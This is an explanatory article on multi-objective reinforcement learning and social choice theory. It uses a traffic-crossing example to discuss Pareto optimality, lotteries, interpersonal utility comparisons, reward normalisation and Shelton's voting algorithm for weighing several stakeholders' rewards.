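# Ranking rewards and costs across multiple stakeholders in reinforcement learning objectives

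## One agent whose actions affect several groups

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Agents trained this way have beaten champions at board games and controlled the magnetic fields inside a fusion reactor. In these tasks, one number can represent success fairly well.

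A single reward number works less well when the agent's actions help some people and burden others. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a lake with a dam at its outlet. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore need the lake level to stay within a certain range so that their land does not flood. Storing more water helps the farmers but raises the risk of a flood. An agent that runs the dam gates follows one rule for opening them, and that rule affects both groups. Whoever trains the agent determines how much the farmers' gain counts against the residents' loss when they set the sizes of the rewards and penalties, even if they never consider the question.

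### From a single reward to a reward vector

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) models a traffic signal this way. The *state*, s, records how many vehicles are queuing in each incoming lane. The *action*, a, is the next phase of the lights, such as green for north–south traffic, green for east–west traffic, or red for everyone. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, which depends on how many vehicles get through and how many arrive. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the queues built up. The *reward*, r(s, a), is minus the total number of waiting vehicles.

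A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Give green to the direction with the longer queue" is a complete policy for this signal. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the rewards collected along the way add up to the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When episodes have a fixed length, designers can set it to 1 and add up the rewards undiscounted. Traffic is partly random, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The usual goal is therefore the policy with the highest expected return, the average over many episodes.

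Röpke's reward is a negated *cost*. A cost is a harm or expense that the designer counts separately from reward, then either subtracts from it or keeps under a limit. Here the cost is delay, and even this simple choice ranks people. Adding up the queues gives a car on a side street the same weight as a car on the main road. The sum omits pedestrians, so an agent that learns from it gets no reward for stopping traffic for them.

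To represent the groups separately, designers replace the single reward with a *reward vector*, r(s, a) = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), which has one entry for each group or objective. States, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. Each policy now has a list of expected returns, V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …, Vₙ(π)), and researchers call the whole model a multi-objective Markov decision process. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, two policies can no longer always be ranked, because the first may be better for group 1 and the second better for group 2. "The optimal policy" then has no meaning until someone adds information about priorities.

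Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, questioned the need for a vector of rewards. His reward hypothesis holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal can express any goal. Roijers and colleagues reply that this implies only that a designer can always convert a problem with several objectives into one with a single reward, which takes two steps. The designer first needs a formula that turns the list of returns into one number, and then an ordinary single-reward process whose expected return equals that number for every policy. The first step is hard when people cannot put a figure on a trade-off, for instance between faster trains and a view that the new line would spoil, and harder still when the decision belongs to a committee or legislature whose members disagree. The second step can fail in practice for formulas more complicated than a weighted sum, because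 the converted rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Hayes and colleagues add an objection that applies even if both steps always work. In practice, engineers tune a single reward by trial and error. They might raise the penalty for a flood, retrain the agent and keep adjusting until its behaviour seems acceptable. The engineers then make a choice that belongs to someone else, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. They also see only the few trade-offs they happened to try.

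### One person's objectives and several people's interests

The same mathematics covers two different situations. In one, a single person cares about several things. For example, a commuter wants a journey that is quick, cheap and comfortable, and each entry of the reward vector measures one of these. In the other, each entry comes from the reward function of a different *stakeholder*, a person or group whose outcomes the agent's behaviour affects. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the word in this broad sense, which includes both people who use a system and people who only feel its effects.

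The difference matters when someone has to choose a trade-off. The commuter can choose among the available journeys, and if the agent trades comfort for speed at a rate she doesn't want, she can correct it. At the reservoir, no one both gets the irrigation water and suffers the flood. A farmer can report accurately what an irrigated field is worth to him, but that doesn't settle how much a neighbour's flooded house should count.

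Hayes and colleagues write that "objectives are not agents", and they criticize papers that treat one person's objectives as rival players and pick a policy by vote or by looking for an equilibrium between them. Comfort and speed have no interests of their own, and a policy chosen this way may not give the commuter the journey they would have chosen. Hayes and colleagues accept the reverse, in which an agent that cares about other people treats each person's welfare as one of its objectives. Its designer can then ask for fairness between those people.

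Each stakeholder may also have several objectives. Pedestrians, for example, want to cross both quickly and safely. Giving each stakeholder a single reward function assumes that someone has already combined these objectives into one number. Vamplew and colleagues describe a fuller arrangement in which the reward vector records values such as safety and speed, each stakeholder has its own formula for combining them, and a further formula combines the stakeholders. They know of no existing system that does all of this. Even using one reward per stakeholder is hard with many groups, since most current algorithms work efficiently with only a few objectives and most studies use two to four. A public system may affect dozens of groups, and any group that the designer leaves out of the vector has no influence on the agent's objective.

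### Three policies at a crossing

In this invented example, a signal controller runs a crossing shared by drivers and pedestrians, and it can learn three policies. An episode is one hour of traffic. Each group scores the hour on its own scale, where higher is better. For simplicity, a policy's scores don't change from hour to hour.

| Policy | Drivers' return | Pedestrians' return |
|---|---|---|
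| Cars-first | 10 | 2 |
| Walkers-first | 2 | 9 |
| Balanced | 6 | 5 |

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. In symbols, π dominates π′ when Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for some i. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no available policy dominates it. The set of Pareto-optimal policies is usually called the *Pareto front*, as in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026).

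At the crossing, switching from cars-first to walkers-first gives the pedestrians 7 points and takes 8 from the drivers. Switching from cars-first to balanced gives the pedestrians 3 and takes 4 from the drivers, and switching from walkers-first to balanced gives the drivers 4 and takes 4 from the pedestrians. Every switch hurts one group, so none of the three policies dominates another. A fourth policy worth (5, 4) would be easy to reject, because balanced is better for both groups.

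More training data would not break the tie, because even exact values for all six numbers would give the controller no basis for choosing. The environment determines what each policy gives each group, but not how to weigh one group's gains against the other's losses. The two columns also have different units, so the sizes of the gains and losses above do not show which group gained or lost more. Pareto comparisons avoid this problem because they compare drivers only with drivers and pedestrians only with pedestrians.

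Pareto comparisons also settle very little. A policy worth (11, 0) would be Pareto-optimal too, since no other policy gives the drivers 11, even though pedestrians would get nothing. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two players who share one machine and negotiate over its policy, and assumes that they will look for a Pareto-optimal one. That is a reasonable minimum, because if they chose a dominated policy, at least one of them could do better without making the other worse off. They still have to negotiate which Pareto-optimal policy to use, and they prefer different ones.

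### Drawing lots between policies

The controller has another option. A *lottery* is a policy that picks at random, at the start of an episode, which of several policies to follow. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which studies one agent acting for several people, uses the same device: the agent chooses at time 0 with fixed probabilities and sticks to the chosen policy from then on. The expected return of a lottery is the average of the returns of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If the controller follows cars-first with probability p and walkers-first otherwise, the result is

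V = p · (10, 2) + (1 − p) · (2, 9) = (2 + 8p, 9 − 7p).

An even lottery, with p = 1/2, gives (6, 5.5). On average, the drivers get the same as under balanced and the pedestrians get half a point more. Any p from 1/2 to 4/7 dominates balanced on average. At 4/7, the drivers average about 6.57 and the pedestrians get 5, as under balanced. So balanced is Pareto-optimal among the three original policies, but not once lotteries are allowed and only averages count. Röpke finds the same pattern with different traffic figures, where a 50–50 mixture of two signal settings beats a third setting that neither beats alone.

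However, no single hour under the lottery matches its average. The lottery leaves one group with 2 every hour, the pedestrians when it picks cars-first and the drivers when it picks walkers-first. Under balanced, no group falls below 5. Suppose a town judges the crossing by the lower of the two groups' returns. If it compares average returns, the even lottery scores 5.5 and balanced scores 5, so the lottery wins. If it judges each hour separately, the lottery scores 2 every time and balanced wins.

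The right calculation depends on how people experience the outcomes. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times can accept a route that sometimes makes her late as long as she is usually on time, so she can judge it by its average over many trips. If the employer fines her for each late arrival, every trip has to be acceptable by itself. Someone who uses the crossing daily for a year will get something near the average, but a visitor who crosses once will get a single outcome that may be far from it.

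Some random choices are objectionable however good their average outcome. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Hayes and colleagues would rule out any policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining the reservoir onto the town below, however good its other outcomes. Flipping a coin to decide how traffic lights run for an hour seems less objectionable.

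Taking turns within an episode can sometimes achieve a similar balance without randomness. Roijers and colleagues give an example with three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time the agent takes them. Alternating between the first two is better for both parties than always choosing the third, the apparent compromise, as long as γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, alternating earns roughly (15.8, 14.2) over an endless run, against (10, 10) for the compromise. "Pareto-optimal" therefore means optimal among the policies allowed, and a designer who forbids lotteries or turn-taking changes that set.

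### Ways to choose among them

To go further, someone must supply a ranking rule that the environment does not contain. The simplest rule multiplies each stakeholder's reward by a *weight* wᵢ and adds the results. With equal weights at the crossing, cars-first scores 12 and each of the other policies scores 11, assuming the two scales can be added at all. Another rule is a *welfare function*, which turns all stakeholders' returns into one score and can favour whoever has least. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one during training so that each learned policy treats its objectives fairly, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one to the totals from a whole episode. The designer can instead limit a cost, such as the time pedestrians spend waiting. Roijers and colleagues stress that this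 is strict, because any policy that breaks the limit ranks below every policy that respects it, however well it does otherwise. If the limit ruled out cars-first, the balanced policy would be the best one left for drivers. The trade-off can also vary. Röpke suggests a signal that clears long queues at rush hour and favours lower emissions at night, and Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that learn many policies in advance, so that the people affected can choose between them once the system is running.

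## Why different groups' rewards have no common unit

The equal-weight sum that puts cars-first ahead by 12 to 11 treats one point on the drivers' scale as worth exactly as much as one point on the pedestrians' scale. Nothing in the example supports this exchange rate, and watching the two groups more closely would not supply one. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person does or prefers fixes their reward function only up to a *change of scale*. Multiplying all their rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, gives a function that fits their behaviour equally well.
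2. The policy that maximizes a sum of several people's rewards depends on those scales.
3. So behaviour alone cannot justify any particular sum.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, raise this problem for an agent that acts for several people with different reward functions. An observer who watches one person act well for long enough can infer a reward function that explains the behaviour, but can't distinguish it from rescaled versions. Economists call this an identification problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines identification as whether data can separate the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

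### Doubling one group's points

Suppose someone records the pedestrians' returns in half-points, so that every number doubles.

| Policy | Drivers | Pedestrians | Sum | Pedestrians, doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars-first | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Walkers-first | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| Balanced | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 16 |

The pedestrians still like walkers-first best and cars-first least, and nobody's experience of the crossing has changed. Yet walkers-first now has the highest sum, by 20 to 14. Cars-first has the highest sum until pedestrians' points are multiplied by more than 8/7, when walkers-first overtakes it. An error of 15% in the exchange rate is therefore enough to reverse the decision.

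Adding a constant, such as 20, to every pedestrian score raises every sum by the same amount, so the order stays the same. This relies on episodes of fixed length, because a constant added at every step would otherwise reward the agent for making episodes longer.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes the same difficulty for an agent that adds up the scores of rival moral theories. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second gets undue influence only because its numbers are larger. People can also exploit the scale deliberately, so Shelton argues in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* that a resident who turns a feedback dial twice as far shouldn't get twice the control over a shared television.

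Changing the scale of one group's rewards does not always change which policy ranks first. A policy that is best for both groups ranks first at any exchange rate. Doubling the drivers' points instead of the pedestrians' also leaves cars-first ahead. The second premise requires only that some changes of scale alter the choice, which is typical when stakeholders disagree.

### What choices reveal about intensity

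One objection to the first premise is that people can show how strongly they prefer an option, as well as which one they prefer. Choices between gambles do reveal this. Suppose a pedestrian is indifferent between balanced and a gamble that gives her walkers-first with probability 3/7 and cars-first otherwise. Her score for balanced must then be 3/7 of the way from her score for cars-first to her score for walkers-first, just as 5 is 3/7 of the way from 2 to 9.

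John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this idea into a general theory. Anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of a numerical score, which economists call *utility*. Here, a stakeholder's return is their utility. The economist Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that such choices give a clear meaning to the claim that one gain matters more to a person than another. They do not give a clear meaning to the claim that a gain matters more to one person than to someone else. On the doubled scale, balanced scores 10, which is still 3/7 of the way from 4 to 18, so the pedestrian's choices between gambles fit both scales equally well.

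People choose more consistently when the difference in reward between two options is larger, but also when they pay more attention, so consistency alone doesn't show how much they care. A common model sets the probability of choosing A over B at 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A pedestrian who chooses A 90% of the time has βd ≈ 2.2, and a driver who chooses it 70% of the time has βd ≈ 0.85. The pedestrian may care more, or the driver may be paying less attention. The choices determine only the product of β and d, so estimating d requires an assumption about β. Engineers make such an assumption when they fit one reward model to many people's pooled comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

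Argenziano and Gilboa challenge the first premise more seriously in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018). Following the economist Francis Edgeworth, they propose the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change a person can detect, as a common unit. They had argued in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016) that real choices contain this information because human perception has limited accuracy, which textbook theory leaves out. Their approach makes each person's utility function almost unique. If a change of policy makes a pedestrian better off by 20 noticeable steps and a driver worse off by 10, the pedestrian's gain is twice the driver's loss.

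Behaviour can therefore supply a unit, but it can't show that one noticeable step should count equally for everyone. Under that rule, a person who notices smaller differences in waiting time would have more influence over the traffic lights than a person who doesn't, even if a long wait harmed both equally. Someone might accept this consequence, but they would need a moral reason for it.

### Minutes, money and years of healthy life

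Designers can also measure everyone's outcomes in one physical unit. Suppose a point on the drivers' scale stands for 100 minutes of waiting avoided across all drivers, and a point on the pedestrians' scale stands for 200 across all pedestrians. Cars-first then avoids 1,400 minutes of waiting in total, balanced 1,600 and walkers-first 2,000. Counting pedestrians' points double is no longer arbitrary, because each one stands for twice as many minutes.

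But the total assumes that a minute is equally bad for everyone. Pedestrians may wait in the rain while drivers stay dry, but a driver may be an ambulance worker on call. If a driver's minute counted for twice as much as a pedestrian's, cars-first would win again, by 2,400 to 2,200. With a shared unit, people can see this assumption and argue about it, but they still have to make it.

Money is useful as a common unit because people reveal what they would pay to avoid a delay, but that amount depends on their wealth. A rich driver might pay £4 to skip a wait that a poor pedestrian would pay £1 to skip, even if the pedestrian minds it more. Adding up these amounts gives a rich person's discomfort more weight than the same discomfort felt by a poor person.

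Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes a more careful method called money-metric utility. The analyst picks a benchmark situation, such as good health and a short journey to work, and finds the income that would make each person as well off in that situation as they actually are. This puts everyone's welfare in pounds, and any welfare function can use the numbers. Roberts notes that the method involves a conjecture about how income relates to utility. Two people with equal incomes in the benchmark situation count as equally well off, although one may be miserable there.

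Measuring benefits in years of healthy life involves a similar step. Health economists ask people how they would trade a longer life against a healthier one, and use the answers to count a year of illness as a fraction of a healthy year. They then usually count a healthy year the same whoever lives it. Many people find that fair because they think lives deserve equal treatment, but no survey has shown that two people's healthy years contain equal welfare.

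Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, discuss measures that allow for differences in taste. These are functions w(a, R) that assign a number to a person's circumstances a together with their preferences R, so two people waiting at the same red light can have different scores. The scores are comparable because someone designed w to make them so, and an argument about fairness therefore becomes an argument about which w to use.

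### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi found a way to derive a weighted sum without assuming any comparison between people. His theorem, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, needs three premises. Applied to stakeholders and policies, they are:

- Each stakeholder ranks lotteries between policies by expected return.
- Whoever decides on everyone's behalf also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some score, W.
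- If every stakeholder is indifferent between two policies, the decision-maker is indifferent too.

It follows that, for some fixed weights and a constant c,

W(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π) + c.

The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that two policies that give everyone the same returns have the same score, so W depends only on the list of returns. A lottery's returns are the average of the returns of the policies it mixes, and by the second premise its score is the average of their scores. Averaging two lists of returns therefore averages their scores, so W must be a weighted sum of the returns plus a constant. If the decision-maker also favours any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

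The theorem does not determine the weights. A town satisfies all three premises whether it counts both groups' points equally or counts pedestrians' points double, but it chooses cars-first in the first case and walkers-first in the second. Even a published list of weights would mean little without the scales used to measure each group's points, since halving the pedestrians' points and doubling their weight leaves every policy's score unchanged.

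The forum essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a separate argument Harsanyi made for equal weights. An impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. If they are rational, they will prefer whatever maximizes the average of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi saw this as a requirement of rationality that needs no extra moral postulate. But the person needs a common scale before they can calculate that average, because they have to decide whether being a pedestrian under cars-first is worse than being a driver under walkers-first.

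The second premise can also be disputed. A town that judges policies by the lower of the two groups' average returns rates cars-first and walkers-first equally but prefers an even lottery between them. Harsanyi's premises require a lottery's score to be the average of its parts' scores, which rules out this preference. Anyone who thinks a fair chance for both groups is valuable in itself will reject this requirement. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which is not so when stakeholders have different beliefs.

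Other critics, including Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, objected to any use of this kind of utility in ethics, arguing that it expresses only people's attitudes towards gambling. A cautious pedestrian and a bold one may accept different gambles about the lights even if each policy benefits one as much as the other.

### Which welfare functions need which comparisons

Using a weighted sum requires comparing one group's gain with another's loss, while other welfare functions require different information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. A *unit* comparison is about how much people gain or lose relative to each other, as in "pedestrians gain twice as much from this change as drivers lose". A *level* comparison is about who is better off, as in "pedestrians are worse off than drivers". A *zero* comparison is about whether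 someone is above or below a fixed point, such as getting no benefit.

The economist Amartya Sen developed a way to match welfare functions to the comparisons that can be made between stakeholders, and Roberts and others extended it. They list the changes to the returns that leave the meaningful information unchanged, then keep only the welfare functions whose rankings stay the same under every such change. A welfare function must also work for any set of returns, rank two policies using only the returns from those two, and rank one policy above another if it is better for everyone. In the table, a and the aᵢ are positive numbers, and the subscript i means that each stakeholder can have a different one.

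| What is comparable between stakeholders | Permitted change to Vᵢ | Rules that remain | Choice at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | aᵢVᵢ + bᵢ | The returns of one named stakeholder | Cars-first if drivers decide, walkers-first if pedestrians do |
| Units only | aVᵢ + bᵢ | Weighted sum | Cars-first, with equal weights |
| Levels only | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | The return at one position, such as the worst-off | Balanced, if the worst-off counts |
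| Units and levels | aVᵢ + b | Plain sum, or the worst-off with ties broken by the next worst-off | Cars-first or balanced |
| Ratios to a fixed zero, separate units | aᵢVᵢ | Weighted product of positive returns | Balanced, with equal exponents |
| Ratios to a fixed zero, shared unit | aVᵢ | Sum of powers, such as V₁ʳ + V₂ʳ | Cars-first at r = 1, balanced at r = ½ |

Sen proved the result for no comparability, and Roberts reports that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the result for units. If the rule must also treat stakeholders alike, the weights in the sum have to be equal. The result for levels, partly Roberts's own, allows a rule based only on the best-off stakeholder. A mild requirement to give people with less at least as much weight as people with more excludes that rule and leaves the one based on the worst-off. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert,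 2004) gives the conditions for the remaining shared-scale results, including the condition that the rule ignore anyone whom a change doesn't affect. Those results need at least three stakeholders, so their entries for the crossing are only illustrations.

If returns can't be compared between groups, a rule for ranking policies cannot both treat the groups alike and prefer policies that benefit everyone. Take two policies with returns of (10, 2) and (2, 10) for drivers and pedestrians. A rule that treats the groups alike must rank the two policies equally, since swapping the groups turns one into the other. Now rescale each group's returns separately, so that the drivers' 10 becomes 11 and their 2 stays the same, while the pedestrians' 2 becomes 3 and their 10 stays the same. If such rescaling shouldn't affect the ranking, (11, 3) must also tie with (2, 10), and therefore with (10, 2). But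 (11, 3) is better than (10, 2) for both groups, so a rule that prefers policies that benefit everyone must rank it higher.

Favouring the worst-off group still requires a common scale, even though it doesn't add anything up, because the groups' scores have to be compared to identify which group is worst-off. If the pedestrians' points are divided by four, the lower score becomes 0.5 under cars-first, 1.25 under balanced and 2 under walkers-first, so the rule's choice changes from balanced to walkers-first.

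Multiplying returns gives a ranking that stays the same when the pedestrians' points are doubled. The products at the crossing are 20 for cars-first, 18 for walkers-first and 30 for balanced, and the doubling doubles all three. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, showed that weighted products are the only continuous rules that work with separate units and fixed zeros, provided that no return is negative. If returns can be negative, only dictatorship works. The zeros also have to be meaningful, because moving them can change the ranking. Adding 20 to each pedestrian score makes the products 220, 58 and 150, so cars-first wins instead of balanced. Even with meaningful zeros, the exponents in the product act as weights that someone has to justify.

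Even when both units and levels can be compared across groups, the choice of ranking rule is still restricted. Roberts gives the example of a rule that treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. A permitted change of scale keeps 10 fixed and doubles every distance from it, so the rule must also treat (10, 10) and (6, 18) as equally good. The rule therefore cannot accept a small inequality but object more strongly as the gap widens. A shared scale with a fixed zero allows a wider range of rules, and Nebel (2024) regards it as the strongest plausible scale for measuring welfare.

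Adding up rewards across three or more groups also requires knowing the sizes of their gains and losses, not just which are larger. If one group gains more from a change than either of two other groups loses, the total may still fall, because the two losses together may exceed the gain. Roberts proves that a rule that uses only the order of gains and losses under the two policies being compared can only add up the utilities of two chosen people and ignore everybody else.

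### Sceptics and defenders

In the 1930s, sceptics such as the economist Lionel Robbins held that comparing different people's utilities is meaningless. Each of us has direct access only to our own mind. A pedestrian would make the same choices if all her scores were multiplied by the same positive number, so an outsider cannot work out the scale of her scores by observing more of her choices.

*The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an essay that builds on the philosopher Daniel Hausman's work, rejects the common response that comparisons are value judgements and so don't need evidence of that kind. A commitment to equality implies how people who are equally well off should be treated, but not whether they are equally well off. An analyst who knows only each person's ranking can match best options with best and worst with worst, but has no basis for matching the options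 in between. For example, both groups at the crossing rank the balanced option second, but they may not do equally well under it. Even matching the extremes is contestable, although several normalisation methods rely on it.

Disagreement among observers strengthens the sceptics' case. Suppose the members of a council each have a complete and sincere view about how drivers' gains compare with pedestrians' losses, but their views conflict. In *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Roberts (1996) studies how to merge such views into one. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and differences, the merged view must copy one observer's. Asking a committee to set the exchange rate can therefore recreate the original problem.

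Defenders of interpersonal comparisons of utility start by arguing that ethics needs them. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, points out that without such comparisons only dictatorial rankings remain, so there can be no ethical measure of inequality. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, shares the view that rational ethics would have little or no substantive content without them. This is a good reason to look for a basis for comparison, but it is weaker as evidence that one exists, since ethics could need comparisons that have no basis.

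Harsanyi defends comparisons between people more directly. Someone with a spare concert ticket will ask which friend would enjoy it most, and usually feels able to answer. He explains this with an *extended utility function*, V(A, R), in which A describes a person's position and R lists the psychological traits that come from their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, V is the same function for everyone, and a friend's enjoyment is its value at that friend's position and traits. We know V only roughly. Harsanyi expects frequent errors about people from unfamiliar cultures, and admits he might never know whether admirers of obscure abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim. He thinks such errors make some comparisons unreliable, but not meaningless.

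Whether this works depends on what V measures. If V only predicts choices, the original problem remains, because an analyst could rescale V separately for each set of traits without changing its predictions. Harsanyi's argument requires V to measure satisfaction itself, with behaviour as one source of evidence and knowledge of human psychology as another. A sceptic who accepts only choices as evidence would reject this. Most people seem to use both kinds of evidence when they judge that a broken leg is worse for one person than a late bus is for another.

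Sen's position requires less than a complete scale. As Roberts recounts, Sen observed that we can easily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. We can make that judgement with only a limit on how extreme the exchange rate could be, without knowing the exact rate. The decision-maker can then rank two options if every rate within the limits puts them in the same order, and leave them unranked otherwise. If the town can agree that a pedestrian's point is worth between 1.2 and 3 drivers' points, walkers-first has the highest sum at every rate in that range. If it can agree only on a range from 0.5 to 2, cars-first comes out ahead at the lower rates and walkers-first at the higher ones, so the two stay unranked.

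## Ways to give each group an equal say

If a town can't agree on how to weigh pedestrians' rewards against drivers' rewards, it can try limiting how much influence each group has over the policy, with a limit that doesn't depend on the units used to record the group's rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman call this principle *proportional say*, and several algorithms follow it. These algorithms avoid the problem of comparing rewards on different scales, but they also ignore how much more one group may have to gain or lose than another, which most people would consider relevant.

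### Rescaling from worst to best

The simplest method gives each group's worst available policy a score of 0 and its best a score of 1, and puts the others in between in proportion:

uᵢ(π) = (Vᵢ(π) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

The designer then adds the rescaled scores, a rule economists call *relative utilitarianism*. At the crossing, drivers' returns range from 2 to 10 and pedestrians' from 2 to 9.

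| Policy | Drivers, rescaled | Pedestrians, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars-first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walkers-first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

Doubling the pedestrians' points no longer matters, because it doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Rescaling also stops anyone from outweighing the others by reporting very large numbers, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out. But at the crossing, each group's favourite policy is the other's worst, so both policies and every lottery between them tie with a score of 1. The rule narrowly rejects the balanced policy but does not settle the main disagreement.

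This tie is central to the best argument for the rule. Harsanyi's theorem shows that a rational decision-maker adds up weighted utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds conditions that do. One is anonymity, which requires the ranking of options to stay the same if people swap preferences. If each option in a set is best for one person and worst for everyone else, the options differ only in who benefits, so an impartial planner must be indifferent between them. When everyone's scores run from 0 to 1, this requires giving everyone the same weight. To extend this result to other sets of options, Peitler and Schlag assume that adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the rest unless it extends the range of outcomes for somebody. Their theorem needs at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, so the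 crossing only illustrates it.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies how separate agents could settle on a compromise, argues for using bargaining solutions instead of starting with rescaling. These solutions pick a point on the Pareto front directly.

Another common method subtracts each group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Cars-first then beats walkers-first by 0.062 to 0.054, nearly a tie. Engineers use the same method to combine rewards when training language models. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks with continuous scores from a reward model. The averages and standard deviations would shift as the model changed during early training, so the method measures them once at the start and keeps them fixed. The paper describes the result as free of scale bias, but dividing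 by the standard deviation is still a choice to treat a typical difference in one reward as equal to a typical difference in every other.

### A fixed amount of vote for each source

Shelton's algorithm, published in 2000, limits influence through votes. Each *source* of reward, such as a person, has a fixed amount of vote to spread over the situations the agent may face. The effort αₛ(x) is the share that source s spends in situation x, and these shares add up to 1. The vote vₛ(x, a) is how the source divides its support between the actions in that situation, and it also adds up to 1. The agent's probability of taking action a is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

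π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

The agent estimates what each source prefers, so people don't cast these votes. It tries various policies, records the average reward from each source and fits a simple model to each, made up of a preferred policy and a number for how much each situation matters to that source. The predicted return falls as the agent's policy moves away from the preferred one. Shelton measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

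The agent then computes a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of votes in which no source could raise its own return by changing only its own votes. The agent starts with every source voting for its preferred policy, then repeatedly replaces each source's votes with its best response to the others until the votes stop changing.

A source's votes are a poor record of its preferences. In Shelton's example, one source prefers action 1 and another prefers an even mix of actions 1 and 2. The second source gets its even mix by voting only for action 2, which offsets the first source's vote. If the first source leaves and the agent keeps the old votes, it will always choose action 2, even though the remaining source wants an even mix. The algorithm therefore stores the preferences and recalculates the votes whenever the set of sources changes.

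Shelton tested this on a delivery problem with three sources, each of which rewards deliveries to its own address. At a central junction, the agent can go to the depot to load cargo or to any of the three addresses. It has no memory and can't tell whether it is carrying cargo, so it has to choose at random. Each source earns the most reward when the agent goes to the depot half the time and to that source's address the other half. If all three voted that way, the agent would go to the depot half the time and to each address a sixth of the time. In equilibrium, each source puts three-quarters of its vote on its own address, because the others' votes already send the agent to the depot some of the time. The agent then makes each of the four moves a quarter of the time, and Shelton's program learned an approximately uniform policy. When Shelton removed one source, the agent changed its policy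 without further training. The same calculation gives each of the three remaining moves a probability of one third.

The other test has two loops that meet at one junction. One source gives a reward each time the agent passes a one-way door on the left loop, and the other gives a reward for a door on the right loop. Adding up the rewards would teach the agent to circle one loop forever, since switching loops gains nothing, and the source on the other loop would get no reward. Averaging the two preferred policies would be worse, because the agent would move at random between the doors and spend most of its time near the junction. Under Shelton's algorithm, both sources place most of their vote at the junction, where they disagree and the choice matters most. The agent picks a loop at random there, then goes round it quickly. If one source is removed, the agent follows the other's preferred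 policy.

Shelton reports that the algorithm settled reliably in these two small simulations, but does not prove that it always will. The preference model also assumes that each source has a single best policy. Giving the delivery agent one bit of memory would break this assumption, because the agent could use the bit in two mirror-image ways that work equally well. Equal votes also may not produce equal influence. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies agents that each optimise a policy against the others' policies. Among agents that receive equal attention, those that optimise harder have more weight.

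Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, limit influence without a game between the objectives, and apply their method to robots. At each step of training, the algorithm works out how the policy would change if only objective k mattered:

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)

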